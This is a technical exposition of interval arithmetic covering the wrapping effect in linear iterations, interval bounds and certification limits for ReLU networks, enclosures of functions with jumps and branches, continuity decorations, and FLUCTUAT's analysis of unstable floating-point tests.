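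Over many steps, the spectral radius of A, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, sets the rate at which the true set grows or shrinks. The spectral radius of |A| sets the rate for the enclosure. In an example from Neumaier, A has rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1/2, so a typical small set roughly doubles in length at each step. The spectral radius of |A| is 10, so the enclosure grows tenfold at each step.

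### A stable filter with exploding bounds

The two spectral radii can lie on opposite sides of 1. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studied a digital filter, a recurrence that smooths an incoming signal u:

xₙ = 1.8·xₙ₋₁ − 0.9·xₙ₋₂ + 0.047·(uₙ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ₋₂).

The filter itself is stable. Substituting xₙ = λⁿ into the recurrence without the signal gives λ² − 1.8λ + 0.9 = 0, whose roots are 0.9 ± 0.3i. Both roots have modulus √0.9, about 0.949, so a disturbance eventually fades by about 5% a step. With a signal near 10, the output settles near 14.1.

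The widths obey a different recurrence, because the minus sign in front of 0.9 becomes a plus. Their equation is λ² − 1.8λ − 0.9 = 0, and its larger root is 2.208. Revol started with x₀ = 0, x₁ in [1, 1.1] and every u in [9.95, 10.05], and recorded these widths:

| Step | Width of the enclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 117 |
| 20 | 323,000 |
| 100 | about 10³³ |

For comparison, Revol ran the filter with each of the four combinations of endpoints for x₁ and u. The results stayed within about 1% of one another. Revol held u constant in these runs, but a signal that varies from step to step could spread the outputs further. The spread still stays bounded because both roots have modulus below 1.

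For any fixed number of steps, the constant is finite and the excess shrinks in proportion to the input widths. But the constant more than doubles with each step, so no single constant covers every run length, and narrower inputs keep the bounds tight for only a limited number of steps. Even with exact inputs, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ at the start would grow to a width of 1 within 50 steps.

In a computation of fixed length, wrapping changes the constant but does not change the order of convergence. In a loop with no limit on its length, the constant grows without limit.

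### A frame that moves with the set

R. E. Moore wrote about the wrapping effect as early as 1965 and 1966. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, dates its discovery to the early 1960s and says that interval methods soon became known for exponential overestimation. Rudolf Lohner, whose doctoral thesis appeared in 1988, developed the best-known remedy, letting the coordinate axes move with the set.

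Instead of an upright box, the program stores a matrix Q and a box Y. The columns of Q are the axes of a tilted frame, Y holds coordinates in that frame, and the set consists of all points Qy with y in Y. A step x → Ax then goes as follows:

1. Multiply A by Q. Both contain single numbers, so apart from rounding nothing widens.
2. Choose a new frame Q′.
3. Compute the new box as (Q′⁻¹AQ)Y, multiplying out the matrices in the bracket before applying them to Y.

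Each step now multiplies the widths of Y by |Q′⁻¹AQ| instead of |A|. For the rotation, the natural choice is Q′ = AQ, which makes Q′⁻¹AQ the identity. Y then never changes, and after 20 steps the program recovers the original square exactly.

If the program chooses Q′ = AQ at every step and A stretches one direction more than the others, the axes all turn towards that direction. They become nearly parallel, and Q′⁻¹ magnifies every rounding error that the program has to add. Lohner's method keeps the axes perpendicular by factoring AQ into Q′R, where Q′ has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is triangular, and using Q′ as the next frame. Each step then multiplies the vector of widths by |R|.

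*A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* (Nedialkov and Jackson, 2001) recasts the geometric problem as one of numerical stability, so that it can be analysed with eigenvalues. Revol quotes the paper's bound for the case where every step applies the same matrix A. After n steps, the initial width contributes at most κ·ρⁿ, where ρ is the spectral radius of A itself and κ measures how far the eigenvectors of A are from perpendicular. If the frame stays fixed, the bound is (κρ)ⁿ, which can grow even when ρ is below 1.

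Moving frames did less well in Revol's experiments than this bound suggests. Each test matrix A had 10 or 100 rows, and the spectral radius was below 1 for A but above 1 for |A|. Plain iteration, fixed frames and Lohner's method all diverged after roughly 30 to 50 steps. Revol blames the extra interval operations that a change of frame requires. Affine arithmetic controlled the growth of the bounds for 10 rows but only delayed it for 100. With 100 rows, it took over 70 seconds, while the other methods took less than 0.2 seconds.

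The simplest method worked best. It finds a k for which |Aᵏ| has spectral radius below 1, computes Aᵏ in advance, and replaces k interval steps with one. For the filter above, the smallest such k is 10. Ten steps rotate the filter's state by almost exactly half a turn, so A¹⁰ has small off-diagonal entries, and |A¹⁰| has spectral radius 0.78. Taking ten separate interval steps instead multiplies the widths by about 2,750. The method requires the same linear map at every step, and Revol describes it as ad hoc.

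Kühn found a simple system on which Lohner's method still overestimates exponentially, and then gave a more general method. He stored the set as a zonotope, the shape made by sliding a line segment along a second segment, sliding the result along a third, and so on. A linear map sends a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Each step's errors add new segments, so the program must regularly merge some into a box, and Kühn's rule nearly always picks small ones. If the products of the step matrices stay bounded, the overestimation after n steps is at most of order exp(c·n^(1/m)), where m sets how many segments the program keeps. With m = 4, the exponent after 10,000 steps is 10c.

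### Row sums in a network

The same rule applies to the weighted sums in a ReLU network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) states it in terms of a box's centre μ and radius r (half the box's width in each coordinate). Before the ReLU, a layer with weight matrix W and constants b produces a box with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r.

A layer multiplies the width of a box by at most the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix, because max(0, ·) never widens an interval. Each absolute row sum is the sum of the absolute values of the weights going into one neuron. The interval Lipschitz constant of the network is at most the product of the largest row sums from each layer.

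In the steering network of Wang and colleagues, the largest row sum is 5 in the hidden layer and 2 at the output, so their product is 10. Following each neuron separately gave 7, while the network's ordinary Lipschitz constant on the input box is 3.

The gap widens with depth. Krukowski and colleagues analysed layers without ReLUs whose weights form a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection in n dimensions), a common way to initialise a deep network. Each row is a random vector of length 1, and for large n its absolute entries add up to about √(2n/π). With 100 neurons per layer, that sum is about 8, so interval arithmetic widens a box by a factor of about 8 per layer, or about 32,000 over five layers. The five layers together form a single orthogonal map, whose output fits in a box only about 8 times as wide as the original. Interval arithmetic therefore overestimates the width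 by a factor of about 4,000.

Trained networks behave similarly. Krukowski and colleagues took points near the boundary between two classes in image data, put a small box around each and bounded the network's output probabilities. Even for fairly small boxes, plain interval bounds often had width 1, the full range of a probability. Affine arithmetic gave bounds much closer to the spread found by sampling 1,000 points per box. Moving frames gave nearly the same bounds as affine arithmetic but were too slow for the larger networks. Wang and colleagues address the same problem by carrying linear expressions of the inputs from layer to layer.

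### Choosing weights that keep the bounds tight

All this takes the weights as given, but a developer can also train a network to suit interval arithmetic, usually by computing interval bounds during training and penalising the network when they are too loose. Krukowski and colleagues found that such training narrowed the gap between plain interval bounds and the tighter methods. Training on larger boxes narrowed the gap further but made good accuracy harder to reach.

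One easy way to eliminate the excess is to forbid negative weights. Every neuron is then a non-decreasing function of every input, so the inputs' lower bounds give the exact minimum output and their upper bounds give the exact maximum. But such a network can only compute functions that never decrease in any input.

Even with mixed signs, the same function can have good and bad networks. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) makes this point with a function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. Two ways to write it are:

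- 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
- max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

On [0, 2], the first gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The second gives max(0, [−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is the exact range. It is exact on every interval because x occurs only once and each step is monotone.

Vechev, Mirman and Baader proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that stays within δ of f and has tight interval bounds. On every box in the region, the network's lower and upper interval bounds are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. The network depends on δ, but the same network works for all the boxes.

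The proof constructs the network but doesn't show how to train one or establish how large it must be. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites a proof by Zi Wang and others that converting an existing network into such a network is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing so.

### Three points that defeat every network

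The same three researchers also proved two impossibility theorems in the 2021 paper. Both concern whether interval analysis can prove that a classifier is correct on a whole interval around each data point, when the sign of the classifier's output determines the class.

The first theorem uses only three points on a line, with an output that should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of any radius below 1 around them don't overlap. Mirman and colleagues proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets interval analysis prove the right sign on all three intervals for every radius below 1.

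The proof takes a network that supposedly succeeds and looks at the midpoints:

1. The output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1. By the same argument it is 0 at 1.
2. A lemma about ReLU networks shows that whenever two inputs give the same output v, some interval strictly between them has an enclosure that contains v. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose enclosure contains 0.
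3. Some interval [−r, r] with r below 1 contains [a, b]. Interval analysis is inclusion isotonic, so the enclosure of [−r, r] contains 0 as well, and the proof that the output is positive there fails.

This looks like a contradiction of the existence theorem, but the order of the choices differs. A small network shows how. For a steepness k of at least 1, let c = 1 − 1/k and

f(x) = 1 − k·max(0, x − c) − k·max(0, −x − c).

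This function is 1 in the middle, falls to 0 at −1 and 1, and is negative beyond them. On [−r, r] with r above c, its true minimum is 1 − k(r − c), but interval analysis subtracts the maximum of each term and gets 1 − 2k(r − c). This bound is positive only for r below 1 − 1/(2k), so the proof works up to radius 0.95 with k = 10 and up to 0.995 with k = 100. For the two outer points, it works at any radius below 1.

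So although each radius below 1 has a network that works, no single network works for all of them. The existence theorem fixes its tolerance before choosing the network, and as the radius approaches 1, the margin between the lowest output and 0 eventually falls below any fixed tolerance.

Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for why the best networks at the time had about 60% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set with a proof of robustness, but above 95% without one. The three-point theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it rules out only proofs that reach the midpoint between classes.

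The second theorem allows some room between the intervals, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with outputs alternating between −1 and 1, and the intervals around them have radius α ≤ 1. Interval analysis cannot prove the right signs for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points on any such network, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 points at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1.

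The reason is again the sum of absolute values. To make its output alternate, a network with one hidden layer has to change slope between the points, and each change comes from a neuron that stays active all the way to one end of the line. The true slope stays moderate because these neurons' contributions cancel, but the interval bound adds their absolute values. At the first or last point, the sum is so large that even an interval of radius α gets an enclosure that contains 0.

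Deeper networks do not have this limit. For the same points and any α below 1, the existence theorem guarantees a network whose signs interval analysis can prove. Mirman and colleagues credit Zi Wang and others with showing that two hidden layers are enough for such approximations. Mirman and colleagues also show that one hidden layer can classify any finite set of points on a line correctly at every radius up to the midpoints, if interval analysis does not have to prove the result.

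Both impossibility theorems assume that interval analysis handles each interval in a single pass, so they don't apply when the interval is split. In the network above with k = 10, a single pass over [−0.99, 0.99] gives a lower bound of −0.8. Cutting the interval at 0 leaves only one of the two neurons active on each half, and both halves give the exact minimum, 0.1. If a ReLU network classifies a closed interval correctly, its output stays at least some fixed distance from 0 there, so by the first-order theorem, interval analysis will prove the sign once the interval is split into enough pieces.

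*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) later removed the tolerance for floating-point numbers by proving that some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the range of the rounded target function. The three-point argument doesn't carry over because it relies on continuity and on radii arbitrarily close to 1, and there is a largest floating-point number below 1.

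## Counterexamples: why a jump keeps the enclosure wide

Dependency and wrapping can make an enclosure thousands of times too wide, but halving the box still halves the excess. If the function jumps inside the box, halving the box may not narrow the enclosure at all. For example, the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero has the enclosure [0, 1] on any box with zero in its interior, however narrow. No better method of evaluation can shrink this enclosure, because the function takes both values on the box.

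### The converse of the convergence theorem

By the convergence theorem, splitting tightens the bounds if there is an interval Lipschitz constant L. Only Lipschitz functions have such a constant. For any two points x and y, let X be the smallest box that contains both. F(X) contains f(x) and f(y), so |f(x) − f(y)| is at most the width of F(X), which is at most L times the distance between x and y.

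The proof does not depend on how F computes its intervals. A function with a jump is not Lipschitz, so it has no interval Lipschitz constant under plain interval arithmetic, affine arithmetic or any other sound method.

A jump also rules out slower convergence. The enclosures of √|x − x| narrow more slowly than the box, but their width still goes to zero. If the enclosures of f did the same, however slowly, f(x) and f(y) would approach each other as x and y did, and f would be continuous.

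The size of the jump is a lower bound on the enclosure's width. Suppose f(x) tends to a as x approaches p from the left and to b as x approaches p from the right, and let J = |a − b|. A box with p in its interior contains points arbitrarily close to p on both sides, so the range of f over the box contains values arbitrarily close to a and to b. An enclosure is a closed interval, so it must contain both a and b, and its width is at least J.

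If p lies on the edge of the box, the range depends on the function's value at p. The step function is 1 at zero, so its range is {0, 1} on [−r, 0] but only {1} on [0, r].

### A drop from 1 to 0

Let f(x) be x − 1 if x exceeds 1, and x otherwise. On [1 − r, 1 + r], with r at most 1, the inputs above 1 give outputs in (0, r] and the rest give outputs in [1 − r, 1]. The tightest enclosure is therefore [0, 1] for every such r. (IEEE calls the rule that always returns the tightest enclosure the natural interval extension, although other authors use that term for plain interval evaluation.)

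| r | Range | Tightest enclosure | Share of the enclosure that f never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0% |
| 0.1 | (0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1] | [0, 1] | 80% |
| 0.001 | (0, 0.001] and [0.999, 1] | [0, 1] | 99.8% |

As the box narrows, the outputs crowd into the two ends of the enclosure, and the join fills in nearly everything between them.

An analyser gets [0, 1] only if it runs both branches. In the GitHub issue *Docs: how to handle branching?*, a user wrote this function as an ordinary one-line conditional and evaluated it on [0.9, 1.1] with the Julia package IntervalArithmetic. The result was about [0.9, 1.1], which is not an enclosure because the input 1.05 gives 0.05.

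The comparison x > 1 had to return a single true or false. It returned false because not every point in the interval exceeds 1, so the program ran only the branch for x ≤ 1. It ran that branch on the whole interval, including the part above 1. The answer therefore leaves out the outputs in (0, 0.1] and includes values above 1 that the function never takes.

One respondent first accepted this answer as valid, then gave an example with a larger error, the function that returns x + 3 if x > 0 and x − 3 otherwise. On [−1, 1], the package returned [−4, −2], which misses every output from a positive input.

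Another reply suggested cutting [0.9, 1.1] into 1,000 pieces, which gave a joined result of about [0.0002, 1.0002]. Splitting made the error small, but the result is still unsound. The piece from 1 to 1.0002 again goes to the wrong branch, so the result misses the output 0.0001, which the function takes at 1.0001.

The user who raised the issue also wrote a correct version by hand. It cuts the interval at the guard by computing max(1, x) − 1 for the upper branch and min(1, x) for the lower one, then joins the results into [0, 1].

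JuliaIntervals' *Philosophy* explains that the package's comparisons now return true or false only when the answer is certain, and otherwise stop with an error. Even testing whether the interval [1, 2] equals itself raises an error, because two numbers from it need not be equal. A Haskell interval library on Hackage likewise stops with an "ambiguous comparison" error when intervals overlap. Stopping is safe, but the program gets no enclosure until someone writes the join.

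### When the program returns the jump

The enclosure of the step function stays wide, but its excess width is zero because the range and the enclosure both run from 0 to 1.

More generally, suppose both branches have interval Lipschitz constant L and the program returns their join without further computation. The lower end of the join comes from one of the branches. The box contains an input q that takes this branch, so the branch's interval contains f(q). That interval has width at most L·w(X), so its lower end is at most L·w(X) below f(q), a value the program returns. The same argument applies to the upper end, so the excess width is at most 2L·w(X), however large the jump.

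So the ends of the enclosure still converge, and a splitting program can still prove a limit on the output if there is a margin between the true values and that limit. It can't prove properties that depend on the gap in the outputs. For example, the function that drops from 1 to 0 never returns 0.5 on [0.9, 1.1], but no enclosure can prove this, because any interval that contains 0.05 and 0.95 also contains 0.5. An enclosure also can't prove that nearby inputs give nearby outputs, because this is false across the jump.

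### Jumps that cancel

The excess itself can stay large when a program goes on computing after a jump. Take two steps:

- s(x) = 0 if x < 0, and 1 otherwise.
- t(x) = 1 if x < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The sum s(x) + t(x) is 1 for every x. But if the program computes s and t with separate conditionals, each has the enclosure [0, 1] on any box that crosses zero, and interval arithmetic adds these to get [0, 2]. The true range of the sum has width 0, so the excess width is 2 on every such box.

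This is the dependency problem again, because the analysis treats s and t as independent when both depend on the sign of x. The resulting overestimate shrinks with the box when the steps are Lipschitz but not when they jump, so splitting the box cannot complete the proof. Suppose the sum must stay at or below 1.5. The true value meets this limit with a margin of 0.5, but some piece always contains zero together with negative points, and its upper bound is always 2, so the splitting loop never finishes.

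If a program assigns s and t in one conditional and adds them inside each branch, each sum is exactly 1. Path splitting gives the same result for the original code because it delays the join.

A single jump can also cause excess that remains however narrow the input is, because later steps act on the values that the join filled in. If y is the output of the step function, then 1/(y − 1/2) is −2 or 2. The analyser's interval for y is [0, 1], so it computes [−1/2, 1/2] for y − 1/2 and has to warn of a division by zero that can't happen. Similarly, y(1 − y) is 0 for both values of y, but even its exact range over [0, 1] is [0, 1/4].

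A jump inside a computation does not always keep the enclosure wide. The function sign(x) is −1, 0 or 1 when x is negative, zero or positive, so x·sign(x) equals |x|. On [−r, r], interval arithmetic gives [−r, r] × [−1, 1] = [−r, r], while the range is [0, r]. The excess width is r, which shrinks in proportion to the box because the factor x goes to zero where sign(x) jumps.

Tupper (2001), in *Reliable Two-Dimensional Graphing Methods for Mathematical Formulae with Two Free Variables*, dealt with both kinds of lasting excess while writing software that graphs equations by deciding whether each pixel contains a solution. His first remedy was to let an operation return a set of intervals. On an interval around 1, the floor function ⌊x⌋, which rounds down to a whole number, then returns 0 and 1 separately instead of [0, 1], and 1/(y − 1/2) gives −2 and 2 without a false alarm. Combining a set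 of m intervals with a set of n can produce mn results, so the software sometimes has to merge intervals, which loses precision.

Sets of intervals alone do not solve the dependency problem. Tupper's example is the equation y + ⌊x⌋ = 1/3 + ⌊x⌋, which is true only when y = 1/3. On a pixel with x in [0.99, 1] and y in [1.3, 1.4], the left side is in [1.3, 1.4] or [2.3, 2.4], and the right side, at his two-digit precision, is in [0.33, 0.34] or [1.3, 1.4]. The interval [1.3, 1.4] appears on both sides, but only if ⌊x⌋ is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Tupper therefore labels each interval with the side of each jump it came from and combines only intervals whose labels agree. This method, which he calls branch cut tracking, rules out the pixel. On s + t, the same labels would leave only the sums 0 + 1 and 1 + 0.

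### Branches that agree at the guard

The absolute value |x| also branches, returning −x if x < 0 and x otherwise. On [−1, 3], the lower branch gets [−1, 0] and returns [0, 1], and the upper branch gets [0, 3] and returns [0, 3]. Their join, [0, 3], is exact. The maximum of two numbers and the ReLU behave the same way, because their branches return equal values where the guard switches.

In general, suppose both branches have interval Lipschitz constant L and agree wherever the guard switches. An undecided box contains a point on the boundary between the two outcomes. This point belongs to both pieces of the box, so the results of both branches contain their common value there. The results therefore overlap, and their join is no wider than the sum of their widths, which is at most 2L·w(X). With one input variable, the widths of the pieces add up to the width of the box, so the bound is L·w(X).

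If the branches differ by J at that point, the join can be wider by J, so its width is at most J + 2L·w(X). The width is also at least J, so it approaches J, the size of the jump, as the box narrows. If the branches agree, J is zero and the width shrinks to zero, so branching keeps the enclosure wide only when it produces a jump.

When a program continues after the conditional, the branches have to agree on every variable that later steps use. The sum s + t is continuous, but s and t are not.

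Analysers that don't cut the box at the guard still get first-order convergence when the branches agree there. Pryce and Keil (2013), in *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic*, define a function called case, which evaluates both branches on the whole box when the guard is undecided and joins the results. For |x| on [−1, 3], the branches give [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], which join to [−3, 3]. They call this a poor enclosure, and it is twice as wide as the range. But each branch's result is as wide as the box and both contain the common value 0, so the join is never more than twice as wide as the box.

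Branching can even tighten bounds. *If-then-else inferencing*, a mailing-list post about the algebra program Maxima, compares x·x with a conditional that returns x·x whether or not x is positive. Over all real numbers, interval arithmetic gives the whole real line for the plain product but only the non-negative numbers for the conditional. On [−1, 2], the plain product gives [−2, 4]. The conditional's guard acts as input splitting, dividing the interval at 0, where x changes sign. The two parts give [0, 1] and [0, 4], which join into the exact range [0, 4].

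Even when the branches agree at the guard, a steep branch can prevent first-order convergence. In an example from Pryce and Keil, a function returns √(x² − 4) when |x| > 2 and −√(4 − x²) otherwise. Both branches are 0 at x = 2, so there is no jump, but the graph is vertical there. On [1.99, 2.01], a box of width 0.02, the range has width 0.4. Making the box a hundred times narrower makes the range only about ten times narrower.

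### Floor, lookup tables and loops

Many programs jump without an explicit conditional. On [a, b], the floor function has the enclosure [⌊a⌋, ⌊b⌋], whose width is less than b − a + 1. The extra 1 hardly matters on wide boxes. On [0.5, 1000.5], for example, the enclosure is [0, 1000], exactly as wide as the box, so a few measurements on such boxes would make the floor function look Lipschitz. But on [0.9995, 1.0005] the enclosure is [0, 1], which is 1,000 times as wide as the box.

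Converting a number to an integer usually drops the fraction, so the result jumps by 1 at every whole number except zero. Rounding to the nearest multiple of q makes the result jump by q halfway between multiples, so a smaller q leaves a narrower enclosure.

A lookup table can have much larger jumps. Suppose a program returns entry ⌊x⌋ of a table that starts 5, 90, 7. It returns 5 just below x = 1 and 90 at x = 1, so the enclosure has width 85 on arbitrarily narrow boxes around that point.

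Interpolating in a straight line between entries removes the jump. On [1 − r, 1 + r], with r at most 1, the output then ranges only over [90 − 85r, 90]. But a common way to write this is

T[k] + (x − k)·(T[k+1] − T[k]), with k = ⌊x⌋,

where T[k] is entry k, counting from zero. On this box, T[k] lies in [5, 90], x − k in [−r, 1 + r] and T[k+1] − T[k] in [−83, 85]. For small r, the whole formula has an enclosure of about [−78, 175], which is about 253 wide and stays that wide as r goes to zero. The formula is continuous, and its jumps cancel, but interval arithmetic cannot detect this. If the program handles each segment in its own branch, the branches agree at 1 and the enclosure is exact.

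A loop's output jumps when the number of rounds depends on the input. For example, a program might halve x while x is at least 1 and count the halvings as n. An input just below 2 needs one halving and ends just below 1, while the input 2 needs two and ends at 1/2. On any narrow box around 2, the final x therefore has the enclosure [1/2, 1] and n has [1, 2].

The base-2 logarithm of an input near 2 is near 1. It equals n plus the base-2 logarithm of the remainder, so the analyser adds [1, 2] for n and [−1, 0] for the remainder's logarithm and gets [0, 2]. The logarithm of the input is continuous and the formula is correct, but the enclosure has width at least 2 on every box with 2 in its interior.

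Some of these jumps are small enough to be harmless. If a numerical solver repeats a step until its error is below ε, its output jumps wherever the number of repetitions changes. If the exact answer is continuous, the outputs on both sides of the jump are within ε of that answer, so the jump is at most 2ε.

Division by an interval around zero is the extreme case, because 1/x goes to −∞ on one side of zero and +∞ on the other. The tightest single interval is therefore the whole real line. Pryce and Keil's draft includes a division that returns two intervals, so 1 divided by [−r, r] gives (−∞, −1/r] and [1/r, +∞).

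### Cutting up the domain of a step function

Input splitting cannot narrow the enclosure at a jump, but it can confine the wide enclosure to a small part of the domain. Let f take d inputs, each in [−1, 1], and return 0 if the first input is negative and 1 otherwise. Splitting every side into N equal parts, with N odd, puts the guard surface, where the first input is 0, inside the middle layer of boxes. The enclosure is [0, 1] on each box in that layer and exact on every other box.

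There are N^d boxes, of which N^(d−1) are undecided, a share of 1/N. With three inputs:

| N | Boxes | Undecided boxes | Undecided share | Widest enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 33% | 1 |
| 11 | 1,331 | 121 | 9.1% | 1 |
| 101 | 1,030,301 | 10,201 | 0.99% | 1 |

The average width of the enclosures is 1/N, so it falls at the same rate as for a Lipschitz function, but the maximum width stays the same. Increasing N therefore helps someone who wants the output at a typical input, but not someone who needs a narrow enclosure at every input. The number of undecided boxes rises even as their total volume approaches zero.

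One layer in N also stays undecided when N is even. The guard surface then lies on the face between two layers, and the boxes on the negative side include that face, where f is already 1.

Equal cuts are also wasteful here, because only the first input matters. Bisecting the first side of the undecided box settles one half with each cut. After 20 cuts, there are only 21 boxes, and the undecided one has less than a millionth of the original volume. If the guard instead compares the sum of all d inputs with a threshold, the surface is tilted and can cross about d boxes in each row, so up to about d/N of an equal grid can be undecided.

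### Recording continuity during the computation

An enclosure of width 1 can come from either a jump or a steep slope, so some interval systems track continuity along with the bounds. Tupper had this idea by March 1996, when his master's thesis used the floor function as the worked case in *Example with a Discontinuous Function*.

In a 2001 paper, each interval is flagged as certainly continuous, certainly not continuous, or unknown. Addition gives "certainly continuous" only if both operands have that flag. The floor function gives it if both ends of its input interval round down to the same number.

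Tupper used the flag to prove that a curve passes through a pixel. If f is continuous on the pixel and has opposite signs at two points, it must be zero somewhere between them. The proof fails without continuity. For example, ⌊x⌋ − 1/2 changes from −1/2 to 1/2 at x = 1 and is never zero.

The IEEE standard calls such labels decorations. Pryce and Keil's draft defines five, from strongest to weakest:

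- com: the box is bounded, f is defined and continuous at every point of it, and the computed interval is bounded.
- dac: f is defined on the box and continuous if only inputs in the box count.
- def: f is defined everywhere on the box.
- trv: no information.
- ill: the interval comes from an invalid construction.

Each operation computes a decoration for its own step, then passes on the weakest of that decoration and those of its inputs. One floor operation across a jump therefore lowers the decoration of everything computed from it.

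| Box | Enclosure of ⌊x⌋ | Decoration |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.7] | [0, 0] | com |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | dac |
| [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] | def |

The floor function is constant on [0, 0.5], so its restriction to that box is continuous. It does not get the com decoration, because com requires continuity at every point of the box even when nearby inputs outside the box are considered, and floor jumps at 0.

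Interval programs also rely on continuity to prove that equations have solutions. They use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function that maps a box into itself leaves some point unchanged. The function that returns 1 for x < 1/2 and 0 otherwise maps [0, 1] into itself, as its enclosure [0, 1] shows, but it is not continuous and has no fixed point. A program that checked only the enclosure, and not the decoration, would wrongly conclude that a solution exists.

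Even the strongest decoration, com, does not guarantee first-order convergence. The expression √|x − x| gets com on [0, 1] because every step is continuous on its input interval, yet it has no interval Lipschitz constant. Decorations can also be too weak. Pryce and Keil point out that √(x − x) is 0 everywhere but gets only trv on any interval with more than one point, because the subtraction produces an interval containing negative numbers.

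Kreinovich, in *Propagating Range (Uncertainty) and Continuity Information Through Computations*, worked out what a tracker can infer at each step from the operands' ranges and continuity. A continuous operation on continuous operands gives a continuous result. Adding x to a step function gives a discontinuous result, because subtracting x would recover the step. The sum of two discontinuous functions may or may not be continuous, so the only correct answer is "unknown". No tracker of this kind can therefore determine that s + t is constant.

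A person who knows that the pieces of a function meet can add that information to the program. For their square-root example, Pryce and Keil write a function by hand that cuts the input at −2 and 2, joins the results and passes on the input's decoration unchanged. The Julia package has a type for piecewise functions that lets the user declare whether neighbouring pieces meet. JuliaIntervals gives an example that defines |x| with this type but omits the declaration. On [−5, 5] it returns the exact range [0, 5] but only the decoration def, because the package treats the boundary between pieces as a jump unless the user declares otherwise.

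## Measurements on numerical programs with branches

A jump of size J keeps the enclosure at least J wide on any box around the jump, but the proof does not give the size of J in working code. Rounding errors can be used to measure it. A computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the stored value usually differs slightly from the exact one. If the two fall on opposite sides of a guard, the machine takes a different branch than exact arithmetic would. Numerical analysts call such a guard an unstable test.

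The exact value and the stored value lie in a box as wide as the rounding error u, and they can take different branches only if the guard is undecided on that box. If the program has Lipschitz constant L, the two outputs differ by at most L·u, plus any rounding in later steps. If the program jumps by J at the guard, they can differ by about J no matter how small u is. Bounding the output error therefore examines how a program behaves on very narrow boxes, for a whole range of inputs at once.

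### Following two runs at once

Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, added such a test to FLUCTUAT, an analyser for control software. Their first example is a program that returns x + 2 if x ≤ 2, and x otherwise. The exact x lies in [1, 3], and the machine's x is too high by a small amount u. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Write the exact input as 2 + ε, with ε in [−1, 1], and the machine's input as 2 + ε + u. This is affine arithmetic, with the same ε in both runs.
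2. Apply the guard to each run separately. The exact run takes the first branch if ε ≤ 0, and the machine takes it if ε ≤ −u.
3. Find the inputs on which the runs part. The exact run takes the first branch and the machine takes the second when −u < ε ≤ 0, which means that x is above 2 − u and at most 2. The opposite case would need ε > 0 and ε ≤ −u, so it never occurs.
4. Subtract the branches on those inputs only. The second branch minus the first is (2 + ε) − (4 + ε) = −2.
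5. Add this difference to the ordinary error, as a separate term that applies only to those inputs.

For an exact input of 2, the correct output is 4 and the machine returns 2 + u. The error is −2 + u, which approaches −2 as u approaches zero.

FLUCTUAT's earlier analysis computed an error for each branch and joined the two. Both branches pass on the input error u, and the first adds a little rounding error, so the joined bound was close to u. That bound is wrong at x = 2 because it assumes that the exact run and the machine's run always take the same branch. Goubault and Putot write that all other existing error analysers relied on the same assumption. FLUCTUAT did bound the exact output and the machine's output correctly, and it warned users when a test might be unstable.

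The analysis compares the branches only where the exact and machine runs can take different ones, and it lets the shared ε cancel. Subtracting the full range of machine outputs from the full range of exact outputs would also be sound, but cruder. For a program with outputs between 0 and 33, it gives an error of up to 33 even if no branch causes a jump.

With two inputs, the unstable inputs may form a narrow strip instead of filling a box. Suppose a program returns y − x if x < y, and x − y otherwise, with x and y in [−1, 1] and an error of at most u in each. If the exact run takes the first branch and the machine takes the second, x − y lies between −2u and 0. The branches then differ by 2(x − y), which is at most 4u in absolute value. But x and y can each be almost anywhere in [−1, 1], so this bound cannot be derived from separate intervals for x and y. Goubault and Putot introduce an extra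 symbol for x − y, which has a narrow interval.

### Continuous and jumping programs in FLUCTUAT

One of the test programs is an interpolator, a common component of embedded software. It returns 2.25E for E below 5, 11.25 + 1.1(E − 5) for E from 5 up to 25, and 33.25 for E of 25 or more. Adjacent branches give the same value at E = 5 and E = 25. With E in [0, 100] and an input error of up to 0.00001, FLUCTUAT bounds the output error between −0.0000355 and 0.000024.

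The steepest slope is 2.25, so input error alone can change the output by 0.0000225. Near E = 5, the two formulas differ by 1.15(E − 5), which adds up to 0.0000115 on the inputs where the runs can take different branches. The sum is 0.000034, close to the wider end of FLUCTUAT's bound. The tests are therefore unstable, but this instability increases the possible output error by less than a factor of two.

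Their square-root program, adapted from industrial code, uses one polynomial below 2 and another from 2 upwards. At 2, the lower polynomial gives 1.4375 and the upper one gives about 1.4142, so the output jumps by 0.0233. The true square root is also about 1.4142, so the jump is the lower polynomial's approximation error at 2.

The earlier analysis bounded this program's output error by about 0.00053, but an input just below 2 can produce an error more than 40 times as large. The new analysis gives a sound bound of about 0.039, nearly all of it from the jump. This bound is 1.7 times the actual size of the jump.

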